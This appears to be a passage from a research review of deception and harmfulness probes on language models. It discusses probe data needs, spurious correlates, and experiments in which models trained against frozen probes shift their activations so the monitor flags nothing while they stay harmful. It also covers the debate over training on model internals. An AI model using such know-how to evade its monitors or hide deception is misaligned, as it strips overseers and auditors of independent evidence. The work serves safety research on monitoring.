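Varying the style of deceptive examples requires enough of them, and real cases may be very rare. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested whether many negative examples can make up for a shortage of positive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. For each number of positive examples, they compared probes trained with an equal number of negatives to probes trained with a much larger set (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

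With only 1 to 10 positive examples, the larger set of negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. So the extra negatives help when positive examples are scarce, which is a different problem from relying on the wrong feature.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the spam probes to text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 3 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell.

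In principle, extra honest examples could stop a probe from relying on some correlates of deception. If a researcher has three examples of deception and all are role-plays, a probe trained on them and three ordinary chats may well learn to detect role-play instead. A thousand honest examples would probably include some role-plays, which would penalise the probe for treating role-play as deception. But this can't work for a correlate that never appears in the honest examples, and Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test for it.

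They also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Doubling the positives with generated spam helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Increasing them ten or twenty times this way made the probes worse on average, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text, which now correlated with the spam label.

### What each remedy requires in advance

Besides the labels, each of these methods needs an assumption or further information about the correlates to identify the concept.

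| Method | What the researcher must know or assume | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training against small shifts | The concept separates the classes by a greater distance than the correlates do | Large, noisy correlates |
| Whitening | The correlates have more variance than the concept | Small, tidy correlates |
| Training on rewritten examples | Which property to vary, and how to vary it without changing the label | Properties that nobody varied |
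| Balancing the groups | Whether the correlate is present in each example | Correlates without labels |
| Adding many honest examples | The honest examples include the correlates | Correlates found only in deceptive examples |

Whitening requires the least information, only the activations, while balancing the groups requires much more. Holstege and colleagues tested one balancing method, Deep Feature Reweighting, which fits the probe to a sample where every combination of label and correlate is equally common. Adding whitening to this method improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two benchmarks.

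Other methods fall between these two extremes. Automatic Feature Reweighting gives more weight to examples that the original classifier predicted poorly, and needs labels for the correlate only to choose its settings. NeuronTune needs no such labels, because it removes coordinates that tend to be large when the classifier makes mistakes. But it needs examples of those mistakes, and a deception probe that is nearly perfect on its own data makes very few.

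Someone who knows of one correlate could use it to choose between whitening and training against small shifts. For Gaussian classes, both give directions of the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, with λ at zero for whitening and larger for robust training. Because λ is a single number, a small set of honest role-plays and lies told outside role-play would be enough to choose it. As λ increased, accuracy on such a set would fall from 99.4% to 18.2% in the exchanged example and rise from 0.6% to 81.8% in the earlier one. But a λ chosen for one correlate may not suit the next. If a probe has learned both a large, noisy correlate and a small, less noisy one, increasing λ makes it rely less on the small one and more on the large one.

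## What happens when a model is trained against its probe

So far, researchers have changed the probe or its training data but not the model. A developer can instead train the model to lower the probe's score. If the probe's direction tracks harmfulness, this should make the model's answers less harmful. If the direction tracks only something correlated with harmfulness, or if training can change the activations without changing behaviour, the score may fall while the model acts as it did before.

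*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen probes, which stay fixed while the model changes, with refitted probes, which are retrained on the changed model.

### Training a model to lower the score

To study harmfulness, the researchers needed models that comply with harmful requests. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed. They trained each probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from an existing dataset.

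At each step of fine-tuning, the model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe scores every token of the answers. With a single linear probe, the loss is

average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β × KL.

The probe's score is z(h) = w·h + b, which is positive when the probe flags a token. The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on ordinary, harmless exchanges, and β weights this term. The loss has no term that rewards good replies to harmful requests.

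The researchers froze the probe in some runs. In others they updated it after every step, continuing from its current weights, or retrained it from scratch. Both kinds of refitting used the original labelled answers, with activations recomputed from the current model.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. StrongREJECT measures harmfulness with an automated score from 0 to 1 for how much an answer helps with a harmful request. The table shows harmfulness on 40 separate requests after training against a single linear probe, and the AUROC of a new linear probe trained on the final model.

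| Probe during training | Mistral, harmfulness | Mistral, fresh probe | Llama, harmfulness | Llama, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The difference clearly came from refitting the probe. But the fresh probe did about equally well whether or not the behaviour had improved, so we can't tell from its AUROC whether the training worked.

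The models trained with updated probes were safer, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Some responses reinterpreted the request, such as a chicken recipe for a "bomb dish" in reply to a request for bomb-making instructions. Others looked compliant but contained nothing usable. A large share, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text, so a low harmfulness score partly reflects broken answers.

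The change was also shallow in one respect. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models further on 400 harmless conversations, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained against a set of updated probes, but only from 0.11 to 0.12 in the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct.

### Why the frozen probe failed

During training against a frozen probe, the average scores of harmful and benign answers fell together until the harmful ones were also below the threshold. The two groups stayed separable. The researchers conclude that training shifted the activations across the probe's fixed boundary without restructuring the concept.

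Suppose harmful tokens score +1 and benign tokens score −1. If the model adds the same vector to every activation, lowering every score by 2, the new scores are −1 and −3. The loss is now zero, and the probe flags nothing. But harmful tokens still score above benign ones, so the probe's AUROC hasn't changed, and adding 2 to its constant b would restore the original scores.

In such a case, the direction still tracks the same property and only the threshold has failed. Probes on Duan's updated models showed a milder version of this, losing much more recall than AUROC. The study reports the frozen probe's average scores after training but not its AUROC, so we can't tell how closely the real shift resembled the example.

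A shared shift could defeat even a probe based on the same direction that the model's later layers use to recognise harm. The shift would at first disturb those layers too, but the researchers trained small additions to the weights of every layer, so the later layers could adjust to the new values. A frozen probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that its direction was wrong.

Refitting the probe stops this from working for long, because the probe's constant moves with the activations. The model's answers then have to resemble the benign examples more than the harmful ones, and the easiest way to do that may be to write something different. This would explain the recipes and the broken text, which differ from harmful answers but aren't good refusals.

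### Directions also turn without a probe penalty

The refitted probes turned by as much as 90° from their original direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually about 90° apart, so the final probe could be almost unrelated to the first. But training can turn a direction even when the loss doesn't include a probe.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a public version of it trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. In each model, Nabi fitted probes to distinguish reasoning questions from factual ones. The probe directions in the two models were about 63° apart on average, yet the AUROC was 1.00 in both. A classifier using only vocabulary reached 0.991 on the same 400 questions, so training may have preserved little more than a representation of the words typical of each kind of question. Nabi did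 not train the second model, so other differences between the two might also account for some of the angle.

Nabi tested whether a probe can still read the information after training and whether the direction stays the same, but not whether the same computation inside the model still produces the behaviour.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tracked frozen and refitted probes through reinforcement learning on coding. The probes predicted which item in a list belongs to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting raised it to 0.792, recovering about half the loss. The rest might be information that the model lost or information that a linear probe could no longer decode, and the study doesn't separate the two.

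A more direct way to test whether a representation has moved is to learn how the old activations correspond to the new ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Dingeto passed the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, between the two sets of activations. This map was fitted without labels, and it restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so a probe's angle doesn't fully describe how a representation has changed.

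Like Duan's results, these support the view that probes can be fooled because of how models store concepts. But they don't show that the original direction tracked the concept, since a direction that tracked the concept's typical vocabulary can drift too.

### What the three views say about the result

If the frozen probe failed because it relied on fragile features, then a small shift in the activations was enough to change its classification. The researchers rescaled the activations to a typical length of 1. To move a harmful token's score from +1 to −1, the model has to shift its activation by at least 2/‖w‖. The study doesn't report ‖w‖. If it were 40, the minimum shift would be only 5% of a typical activation's length, which would fit the fragile-feature view, but if it were 4, the shift would be half the length, which would not.

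On the training-data view, the probe learned whatever distinguished the harmful answers in its dataset from the benign ones. One example supports this. The researchers' trained Llama model answered a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe, and a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. But the recipe itself is harmless, and one example isn't enough to tell whether the probe was responding to vocabulary, as the harmfulness probes of Wang and colleagues often did, or to information the model retained about the original request.

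If a probe detects a feature that only correlates with harmfulness, refitting it on the same labelled answers doesn't fix the problem, because the answers still contain that feature. Training the model against the refitted probe can still reduce harmfulness if the easiest way for the model to lose the feature is to stop giving harmful answers. A fall in harmfulness therefore doesn't show that the refitted probe detected harmfulness itself.

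If harmfulness has several directions, training against one could leave the others intact, and a refitted probe would find them one after another. Training against several probes at once should then work better than training against one. The researchers tested this with sets of probes that flag a token if any probe in the set does. On Mistral, varying the set size from 1 to 64 made little difference. A set of 16 non-linear probes, which can draw curved boundaries, reduced harmfulness more than the single linear probe when the probes were continuously updated. When the probes were retrained from scratch, the set did better on Mistral but worse on Llama (0.22 against 0.10). These results are at best weak evidence that harmfulness has several directions.

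The remaining possibility is that the original direction was good and the model's representation moved away from it. The large angles fit this, but they would also fit a switch between several directions that were available from the start. Two probes fitted to different samples can point in quite different directions even when the model hasn't changed, so the angles need to be compared with the angle between two such probes.

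These measurements would help to separate the explanations:

| Measurement | What it would show | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shift compared with the activation's length | A very short shift fits fragile features | Average scores, but no lengths |
| Frozen probe on data where a correlate reverses, before training | Failure fits an accident of the training data | Tests on new datasets, but none with a reversed correlate |
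| Final probe's direction on the original model | Success means the direction was useful from the start; failure means the representation moved | Only the angle between the probes |
| Steering along the frozen direction, before and after training | An effect that disappears suggests the model stopped using that direction | Steering on the original Mistral with the mean difference, as a rival method |

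Adding Dingeto's map would be useful. If the map made the frozen probe work again on the trained model, the probe's direction would have moved with the rest of the representation. Someone would still have to test whether that direction had tracked harmfulness before it moved.

### Honesty under pressure

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, against continuously updated deception probes. They measured honesty on 100 prompts from MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, to 0.70 with a set of 16 non-linear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear ones. The answers stayed coherent, and the model's average performance on general benchmarks hardly changed.

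The gains are probably real but somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best version of each model by its score on the same 100 prompts. The comparison with frozen probes covers only harmfulness, so we can't say how much of the gain in honesty came from refitting.

These probes were trained on examples of instructed deception. After the models were trained, fresh probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out examples of this kind. The same kind of probe was worse at classifying MASK answers, with an AUROC of 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained ones. So honesty improved on MASK prompts, where the probe was a mediocre detector.

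Training may have made the model less willing to follow instructions to say false things. That would help on many MASK prompts, such as a request for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. It would also fit the earlier evidence that probes trained on instructed lies respond to the instruction. But a model with a lasting tendency to be honest would have behaved the same way here. As with Kumar's probes, distinguishing between these explanations would require testing on lies that nothing in the prompt encourages.

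### How refitting differs from robust training

Training a model against a probe that is also being updated looks a lot like robust training. In robust training, an adversary changes the activations to lower the probe's score, and the probe then learns from the changed activations. Here, the model's training changes the activations instead.

But robust training looks for one direction that withstands every shift up to length ε, whereas refitting trains a probe on the model's current activations, without the worst-case term in the loss. The new probe doesn't have to work on activations from earlier versions of the model. It can therefore be as fragile as the first and still work, provided it is refitted before the model has changed too much.

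A robustly trained frozen probe would probably last longer, but no fixed linear probe can withstand a shared shift of unlimited length. The KL term in the fine-tuning loss penalizes only changes in the model's output on ordinary exchanges, so it doesn't limit the length of an activation shift that leaves those outputs unchanged.

The probe might last even longer if it read only the directions that the output is sensitive to, as Shafran and Geva's causal probes do. A shift in those directions would be more likely to change ordinary answers and so raise the KL term. Later layers could still learn to compensate, and no experiment described here has trained a model against such a probe.

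### What a fresh probe can still detect

On held-out examples from the probe-training data, the fresh probes' AUROC stayed within 0.04 of the original models'. An overseer could therefore discard the probe used in training and fit another. However, the harmful and benign answers in this test came from an existing dataset. In a second test, on the fine-tuning prompts for harmfulness and honesty, the original model wrote the answers. These tests show that the trained model still represents harmfulness and honesty when it processes text it didn't write. A monitor has to detect the harmful answers and lies that the trained model itself still produces, which is a harder and more relevant test.

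Some kinds of training do remove information. Dingeto trained models to bring their activations closer to reconstructions made from written descriptions of those activations. This removed any information the reconstructions had missed, and newly trained probes lost accuracy too.

Training can also be used to keep information readable. Dingeto trained linear classifiers together with Pythia-160M, a small language model, so that the model would keep chosen words readable in its activations. With 8 or 64 words, fresh probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, against 0.77 to 0.80 without this training, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting text. With 512 words, the first version of the method failed. The trained classifiers achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent", but fresh probes showed no improvement, so a probe trained alongside a model shouldn't be used to judge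 the result.

### The dispute over training on model internals

Many people in AI safety think developers should keep probes and similar tools out of training altogether, because a model may learn to defeat the tools auditors rely on without behaving any better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* cites Mowshowitz's 2025 post *The most forbidden technique* for the categorical version of this view. The frozen-probe results illustrate this concern, although fresh probes still worked afterwards.

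The argument became more heated when Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced that it wanted to use interpretability in training. Goodfire's stated aim in *Intentional design* is to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. Critics worried that the company would help frontier developers do this.

Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, defended researching this kind of training, but not using it on frontier models today. Nanda argues that developers already train on imperfect proxies for good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse target is an empirical question. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may also be easier to specify through internals.

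A commenter on the post replied that auditors need a detector that has not been used in training. If a developer trains only on behaviour, an auditor can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the auditor may have no independent evidence left to check. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, and that others might still work if linear probes fail. He also doubts that current tools are good enough to serve as a final test, and says he doesn't yet trust any lie detector.

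They also disagree about whether research would lead to harmful use. Nanda expects that frontier developers would find changing their training systems too troublesome unless the benefits were large. One commenter thinks the changes would take a few days at most, and another warns that developers would adopt a useful method unless someone had already shown that it hides bad behaviour.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) takes a position between these two. Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models, unless interpretability tools become robust to adversaries, which he considers unlikely. He makes an exception for a system that stores beliefs and desires separately. A tool could read the beliefs and influence the reward, while the reward would change only the desires. Training would then put no direct pressure on the beliefs,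 though Byrnes accepts that indirect pressure could still cause problems. When a language model is trained against a probe, by contrast, the loss acts directly on the activations that the probe reads.

Using the score only as a reward would avoid this direct route. Nanda thinks this is less likely to break a probe, but a commenter guessed that it would be worse because what the model learned would carry over to more probes. Taufeeque and colleagues used a deception probe as a reward penalty in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). *Alignment via Training Against Probes* cites that work as part of the evidence that the outcome depends on detector quality, the training algorithm and regularisation strength.

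Nanda expected that a fresh probe would probably work after training against a frozen one, and that regular retraining would make the method more effective. Both happened. But he also feared that retraining would eventually produce models that are hard to probe. In the experiments, training against retrained probes lowered the best fresh probe's AUROC by at most 0.04, though harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers. The harmfulness runs lasted at most 50 steps of 16 prompts each, which is far too little training to rule out the slower loss he feared.
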